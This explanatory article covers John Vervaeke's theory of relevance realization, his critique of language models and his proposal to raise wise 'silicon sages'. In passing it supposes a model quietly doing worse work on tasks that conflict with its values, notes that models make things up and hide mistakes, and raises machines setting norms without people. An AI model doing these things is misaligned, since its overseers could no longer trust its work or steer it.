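# John Vervaeke on AI, the meaning crisis and raising machines toward wisdom

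## Who is John Vervaeke, and what is his theory of how minds work?

John Vervaeke is a Canadian cognitive scientist and philosopher who teaches in the psychology department of the University of Toronto. He works on intelligence, rationality, mindfulness and wisdom, and he reached a large audience through *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, a series of fifty YouTube lectures he began releasing in 2019. According to his University of Toronto CV, which runs to 2022, he has taught there since 1994 and became an associate professor in the teaching stream in July 2020. The university's undated profile, *John Vervaeke*, lists him as director of the Cognitive Science program and of a laboratory for the study of consciousness and wisdom. The Pari Center's *John Vervaeke*, an undated biography for people taking his courses, lists him as a former director of the program but still an associate professor.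 His views on artificial intelligence grow out of a theory of mind that dates back to his 1997 doctoral thesis.

The organiser of an online lecture club on *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis* divides the series into 25 lectures on the history of philosophy, religion and culture, 20 on the cognitive science of wisdom and meaning, and five on recent philosophy. The series had more than seven million views by November 2023, according to the British think tank Theos in *John Vervaeke on fundamentalism trauma and embodying wisdom* (2023). By 2022 Vervaeke and Madlene Abramian were turning the lectures into two books, the first of which was with the publisher Story Grid. Vervaeke sits on the board of the Vervaeke Foundation, which supports his work and offers courses, according to Humanum's *John Vervaeke*. In July 2023 he introduced the foundation's online platform for wisdom practices, Awaken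 to Meaning, on his podcast, *Dr. John Vervaeke* (2023).

### The meaning crisis and the four kinds of knowing

Vervaeke thinks people everywhere are prone to self-deception and despair, and that most cultures have developed practices to counter both. A community kept those practices going, and a shared worldview explained why they were worth doing. In his essay *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing*, he calls the progressive loss of the practices, the worldview and the community the "meaning crisis". He illustrates it with his students' answers to three questions. When he asks where they go for information, they hold up their phones. When he asks about knowledge, they name science, with some hesitation, and when he asks about wisdom, there is usually an anxious silence.

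By "meaning" Vervaeke means the sense of being connected to oneself, to other people and to the world, which psychologists study as "meaning in life". He does not mean a cosmic plan, about which he calls himself agnostic. He thinks modern culture has trouble even discussing this sense of connection because it treats knowledge as a collection of true statements. He distinguishes four kinds of knowing, only one of which consists of statements.

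A teacher at work uses all four kinds of knowing. She knows that the exam is on Friday, which is propositional knowing, and she knows how to explain a fraction, which is procedural. When the back row goes quiet, the silence stands out to her as a sign of confusion. This is perspectival knowing, a grasp of what the situation is like from where she stands. She also knows the room by being its teacher, which is participatory knowing, in which a person and a setting give each other an identity. Her role makes sense because of the desks, the board and the waiting pupils, and it also makes the room a classroom. Vervaeke himself uses the teacher and the classroom to illustrate participatory knowing.

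According to a listener's notes on *Ep. 29* of the series, the four kinds of knowing also depend on one another, propositional on procedural, procedural on perspectival, and perspectival on participatory. A statement is useless to someone without the skill to apply it, a skill fails if the person using it misreads the situation, and nobody can read a situation they have no place in. Much of Vervaeke's later argument about machines depends on this ordering, because a system could store a great many statements without having the other three kinds of knowing.

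### The frame problem

Vervaeke thinks minds depend on the ability to pick out what matters. The people who first saw how difficult this is were those who tried to build it. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Daniel Dennett describes a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot infers that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery along, so it does. The bomb is also on the wagon, and although the robot has that fact in its memory, it doesn't infer that the bomb will come too.

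The obvious fix is to make the robot consider the side effects of its actions. It then stands beside the wagon deducing trivial consequences until the bomb goes off. So the designers teach it to separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the list of irrelevant ones is endless, and the robot is still adding to it when time runs out. In his lecture on the problem, preserved in Petersonsphere's machine-made transcript *Ep. 29 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, Vervaeke argues that the robot can neither ignore all side effects nor check them all. To be useful, it has to ignore most of them without checking them first.

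Engineers first used the name "frame problem" for a narrower problem, the difficulty of writing down in logic what an action changes and what it leaves alone. In a later symposium talk, which Petersonsphere also hosts as a machine transcript, Vervaeke follows the AI researcher Murray Shanahan in treating that technical problem as largely solved. The wider problem of finding what is relevant remained.

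The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described problem solving as a search from a starting state to a goal through permitted moves. If a chess player has F options at each turn and the game lasts D turns, there are F^D possible paths. Vervaeke's figures, in the notes on *Ep. 27*, are 30 options and 60 turns, which give 30^60, or about 4.2 × 10^88 paths. That is more than the estimated number of particles in the universe, and a machine that checked a billion paths every second would need about 10^72 years. Chess is also an easy case because it has fixed rules, a small board and a clear definition of winning, whereas someone deciding what to do about a strange noise in the kitchen has no list of permitted moves.

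### Why thinking cannot explain relevance

"Relevance realization" is Vervaeke's name for whatever solves this problem in living minds. He chose "realize" for its double sense of becoming aware of something and making it actual. He argues that the mental representations, inferences and rules that cognitive science already studies cannot produce relevance realization, because each of them needs it in order to work.

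A cup has more properties than anyone could count, including its weight, its distance from the window and the year it was made. Representing it as a cup means selecting the few that matter for drinking and leaving out the rest. Someone who needs a paperweight would select different ones. The philosopher John Searle observed that every representation presents its object under some aspect. Vervaeke adds that something must already have selected that aspect before the representation could exist.

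His case against inference starts from the sentence "Today will be windy". It has endlessly many logical consequences, and they are the same for everyone. Yet a person about to go sailing draws one set of conclusions, a person with a kite draws another, and someone staying in to watch films may draw none. Which consequences are relevant depends on the person's goal, so logic alone cannot select them. Vervaeke draws here on Jerry Fodor, who himself helped found the view that thinking is computation.

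Rules fail in a similar way. Being kind as a parent is different from being kind as a spouse, a teacher or a stranger. We could add rules for how to be kind in each role, but those rules would need further rules for applying them, and so on without end. As the philosopher Harold Brown argued, at some point a person must judge how the rule fits the case, and that judgement is a skill.

These arguments are strong against the view that thinking consists entirely of explicit statements and rules, but weaker against computational accounts of the mind in general. A system can respond selectively without consulting a rule about what to select, if evolution or training has built the selectivity into its structure. Vervaeke relies on this possibility when he looks for a process beneath the level of statements. In the notes on *Ep. 31*, he remarks that people trying to make AI were already implementing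 the kinds of strategy he describes. He has since hardened his position. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a 2024 paper, he, Jaeger and others argue that no algorithm can fully capture the process.

### A theory of the process

While writing his thesis, Vervaeke nearly gave up the subject because he also saw nothing for a science of relevance to study. He explained the problem to the podcaster Jim Rutt in the last of their five conversations about the lecture series. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 147* is a rough transcript that neither man revised. Science works on categories whose members have something in common. A vet can apply what she learns from one horse to other horses, but learning about one white thing tells us nothing about other white things except that they are white. The example is John Stuart Mill's, and Vervaeke argues that relevant things are like white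 things. One may be relevant because it is large and another because it is small, near or far away, and the same object can matter now but not a second later. Relevance is also not a feature that objects would have in a world without organisms.

Vervaeke bases his solution on Darwin. Biological fitness has no essence either, since one animal survives by being fast and another by being slow and armoured. Darwin described a process, variation followed by selection, that keeps producing fitness as conditions change, rather than trying to list the properties that make organisms fit. Vervaeke proposes to treat relevance the same way, as the fit between a mind and its situation, and to explain how that fit keeps evolving.

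*Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards, 2012) sets out this programme, and Vervaeke goes through its main steps in the symposium talk. Just as natural selection acts on a cycle of reproduction, relevance realization acts on a cycle of sensing and moving, in which what an animal senses changes how it moves, and how it moves changes what it senses next. Within that cycle, some processes open up options and others close them down. His simplest example is attention. While someone listens to a lecture, one brain network keeps their attention on it and another lets their mind wander to lunch. Most of the wandering thoughts disappear at once, but now and then one stays because it matters more than the lecture.

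Vervaeke calls this arrangement opponent processing, in which two processes pull in opposite directions and, because they are coupled, keep correcting each other. The body controls arousal this way. The sympathetic nervous system raises alertness and the parasympathetic lowers it, as no single level would suit both escaping a tiger and sleeping.

The master trade-off in the theory is between efficiency and resilience. A firm that cuts every spare post saves money until someone falls ill and there is nobody to cover. An organism with a limited supply of energy, time and attention faces the same choice, and this is why Vervaeke describes relevance realization in economic terms, as a matter of spending resources well. He then finds the trade-off again in more specific forms:

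- **Compressing against particularising.** A line of best fit through a scatter of points ignores the details and so carries over to new cases. A curve that passes through every point respects the details and carries over badly. A mind needs some of each.
- **Exploiting against exploring.** An animal feeding on one bush spends little effort, but the returns diminish and other bushes go untasted. If it only wanders, it starves.
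- **Focusing against diversifying.** A mind can stake its resources on one line of activity or hedge by keeping several going.

The right setting for these balances changes as the environment changes, and the current balance determines what is relevant at a given moment. The process has a purpose because living things are autopoietic, meaning that they continually produce and maintain themselves, and they can fail at this. Food is relevant to an animal because it has to eat to survive. Vervaeke concludes that relevance lies in the fit between object and mind, not in either alone, and he calls it "transjective".

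Two of his supporting claims are stronger than his argument supports. One concerns the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Vervaeke says that a pair of opposed shortcuts can overcome this limit because each compensates for the other's failures. But the pair is itself a search method, so the theorem applies to it too. The pair can outperform a single shortcut only in environments whose regularities suit it. Since the world is full of regularities, Vervaeke can narrow his claim in this way and keep his theory.

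Vervaeke's other claim is that relevance realization is general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists since Charles Spearman have attributed this to a common factor. Vervaeke argues that every such test requires people to find what is relevant, so relevance realization is the common factor. That does not follow, since most written tests also require working eyesight, which does not explain why the scores rise and fall together. He would have to show that people differ in how well they realize relevance, and that these differences explain the pattern in their scores.

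### The link to predictive processing

By the time Vervaeke returned to the mechanism, many neuroscientists had adopted predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by predicting its input and correcting the errors. In 2022 he published a paper with Brett Andersen and Mark Miller that combined it with his own theory. The paper links the two theories through precision weighting, which is how much the brain trusts a given prediction error.

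In the simplest textbook case the correction has this form:

new estimate = prediction + w × (observation − prediction)

The weight w is the precision of the observation divided by the combined precision of observation and prediction. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a noisy signal has low precision. Suppose a driver expects the car ahead to be 40 metres away, but it looks 60 metres away. On a clear day, when her eyesight is nine times as precise as her expectation, w is 0.9 and her estimate moves to 58 metres. In fog, when her expectation is nine times as precise as her eyesight, w is 0.1 and the same 20-metre error moves her estimate only to 42. Many researchers think attention consists of this adjustable weight, and it does look like a mechanism for letting some information in and keeping the rest out.

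A reliable signal isn't always relevant, however. A clock's ticking is very reliable but hardly ever worth attending to. Vervaeke recalls in the symposium talk that his heart sank when the philosopher Andy Clark described precision weighting as a matter of task relevance, since that would assume what it was supposed to explain. According to the introduction to Petersonsphere's *Exploring the Mind*, the 2022 paper explains relevance through trade-offs within the weighting itself. A brain will chase noise if it trusts every error and miss real changes if it trusts few. Reducing surprise in one place tends to increase it in another, so the brain has to keep adjusting the balance. Vervaeke compares the two theories to the two halves of modern biology. Prediction is like Mendel's genetics, the basic machinery, and relevance realization is like Darwinian evolution, which emerges when that machinery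 has to operate in a changing and demanding world.

Philosophers who work on the frame problem have not accepted that predictive processing solves it. *Framing the predictive mind* is largely sympathetic to the work by Andersen and his colleagues but disputes the claim that relevance simply is precision weighting. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) examines active inference, the branch of predictive processing that also covers action, and concludes that it, like every other framework in cognitive science, has failed to solve the problem of relevance. If that is right, Vervaeke's theory has not solved it either.

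The theory is only partly formalised, and its central claim has had little direct testing. By its own description, the 2012 paper offers the beginnings of a theory. Vervaeke says it includes some mathematics and proposals for building the mechanisms. Researchers had long studied many of the parts separately, including the control of arousal and the choice between exploring and exploiting. The new claim is that a single evolving balance runs through all of them. Testing it would require measuring that balance in a person independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain, then predicting what the person will notice or miss. Until then, almost any choice can be explained after the fact as the result of a good or bad balance. Vervaeke is still developing the theory, and *Dr. John Vervaeke* (2025) carried a solo lecture on relevance realization and predictive processing in September of that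 year.

### Wisdom as a practice

Vervaeke's account of how minds ignore things also explains how they go wrong. Judging that something matters means judging that other things do not, and that judgement may be mistaken. His example, which Stefan Lesser quotes in *Problem solving and combinatorial explosion*, again comes from chess. A player who cannot search every path uses good shortcuts, such as controlling the centre of the board and guarding the queen. These make the game manageable, but a strong opponent who notices them can keep the player's attention on the centre and win at the edges.

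A chess player at least finds out when a bias has misled them. Outside games, a bias can persist because it governs what a person notices, including the evidence against it. This is what Vervaeke means by self-deception. He does not think anyone can be cured of it, because a mind without biases would be stuck like Dennett's robot beside the wagon. He also does not think more information is the remedy. "Knowledge is about overcoming ignorance. Wisdom is about overcoming foolishness," he said on The Tim Ferriss Show in February 2023. A foolish person in this sense may have all the facts and be unable to see which ones matter.

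Insight does help. It is the moment when something a person had dismissed turns out to matter and the whole problem looks different. In their 2013 book chapter, *Relevance, Meaning and the Cognitive Science of Wisdom*, Vervaeke and Ferraro describe wisdom as a life-improving transformation of a person's own thinking, in a broad sense that includes emotion and perception. Vervaeke's later essay divides wisdom into reducing self-deception and strengthening the connection to the world that relevance realization provides. Both involve all four kinds of knowing, so reading about one's biases is not enough. Someone may accept that she interrupts people and still not hear herself doing it. She has to train what she notices, and possibly change who she is in the conversation.

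Vervaeke therefore recommends an "ecology of practices", a set of exercises that make up for one another's weaknesses. He distrusts any single method, and told Ferriss that intuition, emotion and logic can each lead a person astray. He also thinks the practices need a community. He writes that people who have left religion often assemble their own set without independent correction or a tradition to guide them, so they choose the exercises with the same judgement the exercises are supposed to correct.

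## What does he say today's AI lacks?

Vervaeke argues that companies are making machines more intelligent without giving them any way to deal with the self-deception that intelligence brings. He made this case in an April 2023 video essay, *AI: The Coming Thresholds and The Path We Must Take*, and again in early 2024 in a recorded conversation with the Catholic philosopher D. C. Schindler, the icon carver Jonathan Pageau and their host, Ken Lowry. He says language models get their sense of what matters from the people whose writing they learn from. This makes them good at solving problems but not rational, because rationality requires caring about the truth. He thinks only something that keeps itself alive can care, so genuine intelligence requires life.

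### Borrowed relevance

Vervaeke says today's AI relies on people's judgments about what matters. For example, someone writing a road report mentions ice on a bridge but not the colour of the railings, and a model that learns to predict such reports picks up that decision without having to make it. He says AI also relies on the judgments people make when they organise the internet, choose training data and correct a model's answers. He calls the result a "pantomime" of intelligence.

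Vervaeke's complaint is partly scientific. A system that learned from human text doesn't explain how a chimpanzee can be intelligent without language. He says he had feared since about 2001 that engineers would "hack" their way to powerful machines before anyone understood intelligence, and he thinks language models have confirmed that fear. This part of his argument is sound, because building a good text predictor doesn't give us a theory of how an animal picks out what matters.

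It is harder to show that the models have no sense of relevance of their own. A radiologist also learned from other people what to look for on a scan, and now she sees it for herself. Developers also no longer rely on imitation alone. They train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, such as programming tasks, and give credit for any solution that works. By late 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Nobody had written down which ideas would work, so the models could not have copied that from their training text, although they may have learned from it how mathematicians usually proceed.

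### Do the models have general intelligence?

In the 2024 conversation Vervaeke also said that the models lacked general intelligence in any measurable sense. He explained that if Pageau took a maths test and a reading test, each score would predict the other well. But a language model could score in the top tenth on a law exam and still fail to write a good grade 11 philosophy essay.

The comparison misuses the statistic, because a correlation exists only across a group. Maths and reading scores can be correlated among a thousand people even though a few of them are brilliant at algebra and hopeless at essays. An uneven model is like one of those few people. To find out whether models have a general factor, researchers must test many of them and see whether those that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, also do well on the others.

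Language models' scores on different tests do correlate. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that a single factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores across 591 models, compared with 40 to 50% in typical human samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts it at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. The three studies used different tests and methods, so the higher figures don't show that the factor is getting stronger.

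Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence. Their tests resembled one another, which may have inflated the result, and they expected a generally intelligent system to show spatial as well as verbal ability. If models with more parameters and more training data do better at nearly everything, the factor may also largely measure scale.

Even so, the finding is awkward for Vervaeke, who treats the correlation between people's scores on different tests as a sign of relevance realization. The models' scores are correlated too, so he must either accept that the models realize relevance or stop treating the correlation as a sign of it.

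His example of the school essay is out of date, since current models write such essays easily. He has also changed his wording. The description of Vervaeke's lecture *What AI Can Never Be*, released on 30 May 2025, grants that language models show "forms of generalized intelligence", but one of the lecture's chapters is titled "LLMs and the Illusion of Generalization". Vervaeke goes further in his undated essay on meaning and information, where he describes artificial general intelligence as already changing how people work and communicate.

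### Intelligence without rationality

Vervaeke distinguished intelligence from rationality in machines well before ChatGPT appeared. In an October 2018 talk at the University of Toronto, part of the series *Ethics of AI in Context*, he argued that the biases an intelligent agent gets from its shortcuts often reinforce one another, so greater intelligence may bring a greater capacity for self-deception. Developers may also build their own biases into a machine without noticing, so he thought people trying to create general intelligence had an ethical obligation to cultivate wisdom in themselves.

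He supports the distinction with research on people. In 2024 he said that intelligence explains maybe 30% of the variation in rationality. In *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), the psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reported a correlation of about 0.7 between cognitive ability and the total score on their test of rational thinking. Squaring that correlation gives the share of variation explained, which is nearly half. For some individual biases, such as favouring evidence for one's own side, Stanovich and West had earlier found almost no link with cognitive ability. Vervaeke's 30% lies within this range, but the share depends heavily on which kind of rationality the test measures.

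These figures show that clever people can be irrational, but not how far intelligence and rationality separate in a machine. Researchers would have to measure that directly. In 2024 Vervaeke said that the models had no significant capacity for self-correction. That no longer describes what they can do, because current models check their intermediate steps, abandon approaches that fail and repair their own code. They still make things up, and they don't always report their mistakes. Vervaeke could answer that even a model that corrects itself perfectly does so because people trained it to, and has no interest of its own in being right.

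### Caring and staying alive

Vervaeke thinks rationality depends on caring, since an agent has to want to correct its self-deception. For example, a researcher who gets a result that contradicts her favourite theory could ignore it and nobody would know. If she goes back and checks, it is because she minds being wrong. He thinks relevance depends on caring too, because to find something relevant is to care about it and not about the alternatives.

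"Caring" could mean a lasting tendency to pursue the truth, even when that means giving up something else. A machine could have such a tendency, and researchers can test for it. "Caring" could also mean that something matters to the machine itself, which performance alone cannot show. For example, a model that quietly did worse work on tasks that conflicted with its expressed values would appear to be weighing those values, but this would not prove that anything mattered to it.

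Vervaeke wants caring in the stronger sense, which he grounds in autopoiesis, the self-making that gives an animal a reason to look for food. A candle flame organises itself too, but it does nothing to find more wax. Vervaeke says language models also organise themselves to some extent during training, but they do not produce or protect themselves. Everything they do is for us, so they have no reason to care about the information they process.

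The argument explains why food matters to an animal better than it explains why truth matters to anyone. A bacterium maintains itself and has no interest in truth, while some people have died rather than deny what they believed. Something else must connect survival to the love of truth. *Naturalizing relevance realization*, the 2024 paper that Vervaeke wrote with Johannes Jaeger, Anna Riedl, Alex Djedovic and Denis Walsh, concedes in a note that this kind of connection is "not fully developed or understood". The fact that everything known to care is alive doesn't show that caring requires life. Everything known to care is also made of cells, and Vervaeke doesn't think a mind has to be.

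*An interesting video about implications* (2023), a blog post written thirty minutes into watching the video essay, argues that "autopoiesis" and "emergence" are stand-ins for things we don't understand. This dismisses autopoiesis too quickly, since biologists can describe it in a living cell in some detail, but the criticism is fairer when applied to the step from self-maintenance to caring about the truth.

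Vervaeke also uses "intelligence" in two ways. When he warns about irrational machines, he calls them highly intelligent, but when he discusses life, he says they only imitate intelligence. Both claims can be true if the first kind of intelligence is skill at solving problems and the second requires having something at stake. In that case, his conclusion that genuine intelligence requires life doesn't limit which problems lifeless machines will solve.

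### Why the 2024 paper says agency is not computation

*Naturalizing relevance realization* tries to ground the argument in biology. It begins by distinguishing a small world, such as noughts and crosses, where someone has specified all the possibilities in advance, from a large world, such as a farm, where nobody has. If a farmer notices that her sheep are losing weight, the cause might be the grass, a parasite, a neighbour's dog or something she has never heard of. Once she decides that the problem is the feed, a program can calculate the cheapest mixture that would fix it. Her decision turns an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one, and according to the paper, no algorithm can take this step for itself.

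A second program that chose the problem would need a list of possible problems and a way of comparing them, and someone would have to supply both. Vervaeke finds the same regress in rules, and he and his co-authors conclude from it that relevance realization cannot be an algorithm. They compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved.

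On this account, organisms can do what algorithms cannot because they set their own goals. A living cell builds its molecules, keeps its internal chemistry within certain limits and controls what crosses its membrane. Each of these activities depends on the other two. Enzymes, for instance, speed up the reactions that produce more enzymes. The paper calls this circular dependence organisational closure. The cell dies if it breaks down, so the cell has the goal of staying alive, which nobody gave it.

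A cell must also act on expectations. When a bacterium swims towards a higher concentration of sugar, it acts as if it expects to find food there. It isn't aware of this expectation, which evolution built into its chemistry. As it moves, it meets new opportunities and dangers, which change what it can do and what it needs to do next. The paper argues that goals, actions and opportunities keep reshaping one another, so nobody could list all the possibilities beforehand. Someone else sets a machine's target, even if the machine appears to have expectations too.

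The paper also finds a gap in Vervaeke's own earlier work. His theory of relevance as allocating limited resources and his later work linking it to predictive processing both assumed that an agent has goals. The paper adds that both can still be read as theories of computation.

Its case against computation draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no algorithm could completely capture a system with this circular organisation. In 2009 Matteo Mossio and colleagues simulated Rosen's model in lambda calculus, a standard formal language for computation. Vervaeke and his co-authors accept the simulation but say it leaves out the physical problem that the parts of a real cell must already exist to make one another. They also agree that Rosen was wrong to focus on computability, and claim instead that nobody can completely formalise a living thing.

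That claim is too weak to support the paper's conclusion about machines. A formal description of a thunderstorm or a physical computer may also leave something out, but an incomplete description of a thing doesn't show what the thing can or cannot do.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) point out in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* that modelling a thing as a computation does not make it one. An engineer can write an algorithm for a Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine, but the governor calculates nothing. This supports Vervaeke, because even a perfect computer model of a cell would not prove that the cell computes. But they also note that nobody has proved that nature contains undecidable processes, which no algorithm could settle. The existing proofs concern idealised models that involve some kind of infinity. The 2024 paper can therefore use Gödel's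 theorems as an analogy, but not as direct evidence about living things.

Computationalists, who think that minds are a kind of computation, can also use the bacterium to make a good reply. The paper itself says that the bacterium acquired its sense of what is relevant through trial and error over countless generations. Training also shapes a neural network through trial and error, without anyone writing down rules of relevance. The paper answers that people choose what the network learns to do, whereas the bacterium pursues its own survival. With this answer, the paper gives up the claim about framing problems and returns to the claim about self-maintenance.

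If a machine did start to frame problems well, a defender of the paper could say that its programmers had given it a large enough frame to begin with. The paper makes a similar argument against programs that switch between several frames. But a defender could say this about any success, so no machine's performance could count as evidence against the claim.

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher who has recorded conversations with Vervaeke, has taken a computational approach to motivation. Rutt says in *EP 334 Worldviews Joscha Bach* that Bach created MicroPsi, a cognitive architecture for studying how emotion, motivation and cognition are related. A computationalist could use such an architecture to give a robot a need for energy that directs its attention. Vervaeke and his co-authors would say that the robot "wants" energy only figuratively, because a programmer chose the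 goal. The computationalist can reply that people care about their needs even though evolution gave them those needs. To answer this objection, Vervaeke has to show that a need belongs to an agent only if the agent physically makes itself.

### Could an artefact have a mind?

Vervaeke thinks present language models mostly simulate intelligence. He does not think a mind must be born, however, and he thinks a different kind of artefact might be intelligent. He distinguishes simulating a process from instantiating it, which means actually carrying it out. For example, an aeroplane that takes him to Dallas really flies there. Early inventors copied insects and birds, which use their wings for both lift and propulsion. Engineers succeeded once they realised that separate parts could do the two jobs, and building these machines taught people something about flight.

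The example also weakens his complaint that language models do not explain a chimpanzee's intelligence. An aeroplane flies even though studying its engine teaches us little about a sparrow's muscles. A model could likewise be intelligent in a way that no animal is.

The artefact he has in mind would have to make and maintain itself. In 2024 he said that some of his graduate students were working on chemical systems that sustain their own reactions and also solve problems. He also mentioned the biologist Michael Levin's research, although *Naturalizing relevance realization* treats Levin as a leading example of the computationalism it rejects. The paper ends by declaring that no machine will ever understand why life is meaningful, but it defines machines as algorithms and their physical implementations. A self-making artefact would not count as a machine under this definition, so Vervaeke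 can accept this and still hope for artificial minds.

Schindler doubted that anyone could build such a thing. When people call a machine intelligent, he said, they mean that it behaves intelligently, but intelligence is a way of being before it is a way of acting. He borrowed the philosopher Robert Spaemann's principle that if we define a thing by what it achieves, anything that achieves the same can replace it. A machine could fly as well as a bird without being a bird or experiencing what a bird experiences. Schindler traced the difference to unity. An engineer assembles a machine from parts, whereas a living thing is already a whole when its parts develop, and it receives that wholeness from its parents.

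Vervaeke agreed that intelligence is a way of being, and said this was why today's models lack it. But he objected to the idea that an artefact could never have it, and he suspected Schindler of vitalism, the belief that living things contain some special ingredient. He pointed out that a human body is a society of billions of cells, so a whole can emerge from parts that organise themselves. He also argued that consciousness affects what people do, which makes it hard to separate being conscious from behaving consciously. Schindler denied that he was proposing a secret ingredient. He accepted that people might make a living artefact if they derived it from something already alive, as in cloning.

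Schindler's objection is a problem for Vervaeke as well as for computationalists. If a chemical robot repaired itself, looked for energy and avoided damage, Vervaeke would have to judge from these activities that it was alive and cared about its survival. Schindler would say that he had again mistaken doing for being. Vervaeke has a partial answer, because an engineer can check whether the robot really replaces its own parts, but no such inspection would show whether anything mattered to it.

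His position on machine consciousness is equally open. In 2024 he said that rationality may need "something like consciousness". *Naturalizing relevance realization* suggests that consciousness grew out of the agency of simpler organisms and is not a form of computation, but the paper calls this account speculative and doesn't define consciousness. On Vervaeke's view, then, a conscious machine would have to be alive, but he hasn't said what else it would need.

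According to the description of his May 2025 lecture *What AI Can Never Be*, Vervaeke argues that "the current paradigm of AI" cannot produce consciousness, agency or true understanding, because it lacks embodiment, caring and participatory knowing. That criticism applies to language models and similar systems, so it is narrower than the title suggests. It leaves room for the self-making artefacts he had discussed with Schindler the year before, when he gave "a qualified yes" to the question of whether they could come to care about the truth.

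## How would he make AI wise, and would it work?

Vervaeke thinks that if people build machines able to care, they should raise them much as they raise children, so that the machines come to love what is true, good and beautiful. He doesn't think developers can make a powerful machine safe by writing human values into it. He made this proposal in an April 2023 video essay, also released as the podcast *AI: The Coming Thresholds and The Path We Must Take* (2023). He previewed the essay in *John Vervaeke Live Q and A* (2023).

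The essay has a scientific, a philosophical and a spiritual part. The scientific part argues that engineers have built something powerful without explaining intelligence. In the preview, however, a viewer asked whether GPT-4 realizes relevance, and Vervaeke answered that to some degree it does. Deep learning both compresses its data and particularises, a combination his 2012 paper had already compared to evolution, and GPT-4 makes predictions, though only about text. But information is relevant only to something with needs, and GPT-4 has none.

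In the philosophical part, Vervaeke warns of machines that are both highly intelligent and highly irrational. In the spiritual part, he asks what happens when companies, states and armies release a power they don't understand, and argues that people will need theology again. He ends by calling the present a *kairos* (Greek for a decisive moment), possibly the greatest the world has seen.

### Thresholds instead of forecasts

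Vervaeke called it ridiculous to predict, as some people did in early 2023, that AI would bring utopia or that it would kill everyone within a year. He objected that the forecasters were extending a graph of one variable when AI depends on many, and that people are bad at judging exponential growth. He also expects diminishing returns. He compares AI to civilisations, which pool many people's intelligence to solve problems but still sometimes collapse.

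Vervaeke offers thresholds rather than forecasts. At each threshold, people must decide whether to give machines a further capacity. This has the advantage of keeping the responsibility with people, who can still refuse, but it assumes that somebody will notice the decision and make it. Developers, for example, trained models to check their own work because this made the models better at mathematics and programming, and the public had no say in whether machines should correct themselves.

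Vervaeke also has to rely on some forecasts. He expects irrational machines to cost companies millions of dollars, and those losses to push the companies towards making the machines rational.

### Three decisions and their costs

Vervaeke begins with the choice of whether to make machines that can correct themselves. Without that ability, in his view, they will keep getting better at solving problems but have no defence against self-deception. To provide it, people will have to give the machines some awareness of their own thinking and a reason to want to correct it.

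Since he thinks only a self-maintaining thing can have such a reason, people must then decide whether to build machines with bodies that maintain themselves. He expects this to be "wickedly expensive" in energy, and he agreed when an interviewer suggested in early 2024 that it would also mean mining a lot of rare metal. He thinks robotic bodies would make the alignment problem worse by orders of magnitude. According to the blogger Bill Benzon's notes on the video, Vervaeke and his colleagues also worry that the pornography industry and the military will lead the development of embodied AI.

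The remaining decision is whether to let machines form a society. Vervaeke gives two reasons why a rational machine could not exist alone. One is the trade-off between bias and variance, which is the statistical version of the trade-off between compressing and particularising. He doesn't explain why this calls for a group, but machines that err in different directions could catch mistakes that any one of them would miss.

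His other reason comes from Hegel, who argued that people become answerable to norms by recognising one another as able to judge. A scientist working alone can't easily tell a good standard from a habit. A colleague whose judgement she respects, and who respects hers, can tell her when she has lowered her standards. Machines would therefore need something like a culture. Vervaeke says the drawbacks at this stage become ethical as well as economic. There is also a political risk that the machines might work out their norms among themselves and leave people out of the discussion.

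### Silicon sages

Suppose people decide in favour each time. Vervaeke said in the preview that giving such machines our values would be a "weird project", and that the machines should care about the truth for themselves. In the 2024 conversation with Pageau and Schindler, he said more boldly that people should "align them to God", which he meant non-theistically, and then stop worrying about how the machines will treat us.

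He reasons that a machine that really cares about the truth will try to understand the world and find that it can't, because reality will be far more complex than the machine, however intelligent it becomes. It will therefore learn humility, as wise people do. A humble machine would have no reason to set itself up as a god. It could join a community with people, who are also small compared with reality. Vervaeke chose the name "silicon sages" to make clear that he doesn't want anyone to build gods.

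He sees three possible outcomes. The machines might become enlightened and help people become enlightened too, since enlightened beings have always tried to help others. They might fail, and their failure would show what is distinctive about people and how to cultivate it. Or they might become enlightened and leave, like the AI in the film *Her*. He considers this the least likely because history has no record of sages behaving that way.

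The joke points to a weakness in the argument, because humility about what one knows is different from kindness. An astronomer may feel tiny before the universe and still treat her assistants badly. A machine could recognise how little it understands of reality and also notice that it understands much more than we do. Vervaeke answers that caring grows along with rationality, and he points to Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha. But all three were humans who grew up among other people and depended on them. Their followers also remembered them partly for their compassion, so we would have little record of brilliant, truth-loving people who lacked it.

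David Dalrymple, an AI researcher known as Davidad, is pursuing a similar idea called "Bodhitropic Alignment". According to *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he wants AI systems to design their successors to cultivate the wisdom to help all beings, with an ever wider scope of care.

### *Mentoring the Machines*

Shawn Coyne, who runs the publisher Story Grid, saw the video essay and offered to turn it into a book for general readers. Coyne supplied most of the storytelling and metaphors for *Mentoring the Machines*, and Vervaeke looked after the argument and the science. They planned four parts and a complete volume, all to appear between August and December 2023:

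- *Orientation* introduces the problem.
- *Origins* traces the wish to build thinking machines back to the Bronze Age.
- *Thresholds* covers the steps by which machines might reach consciousness, rationality and wisdom.
- *Alignment* gives the authors' recommendations.

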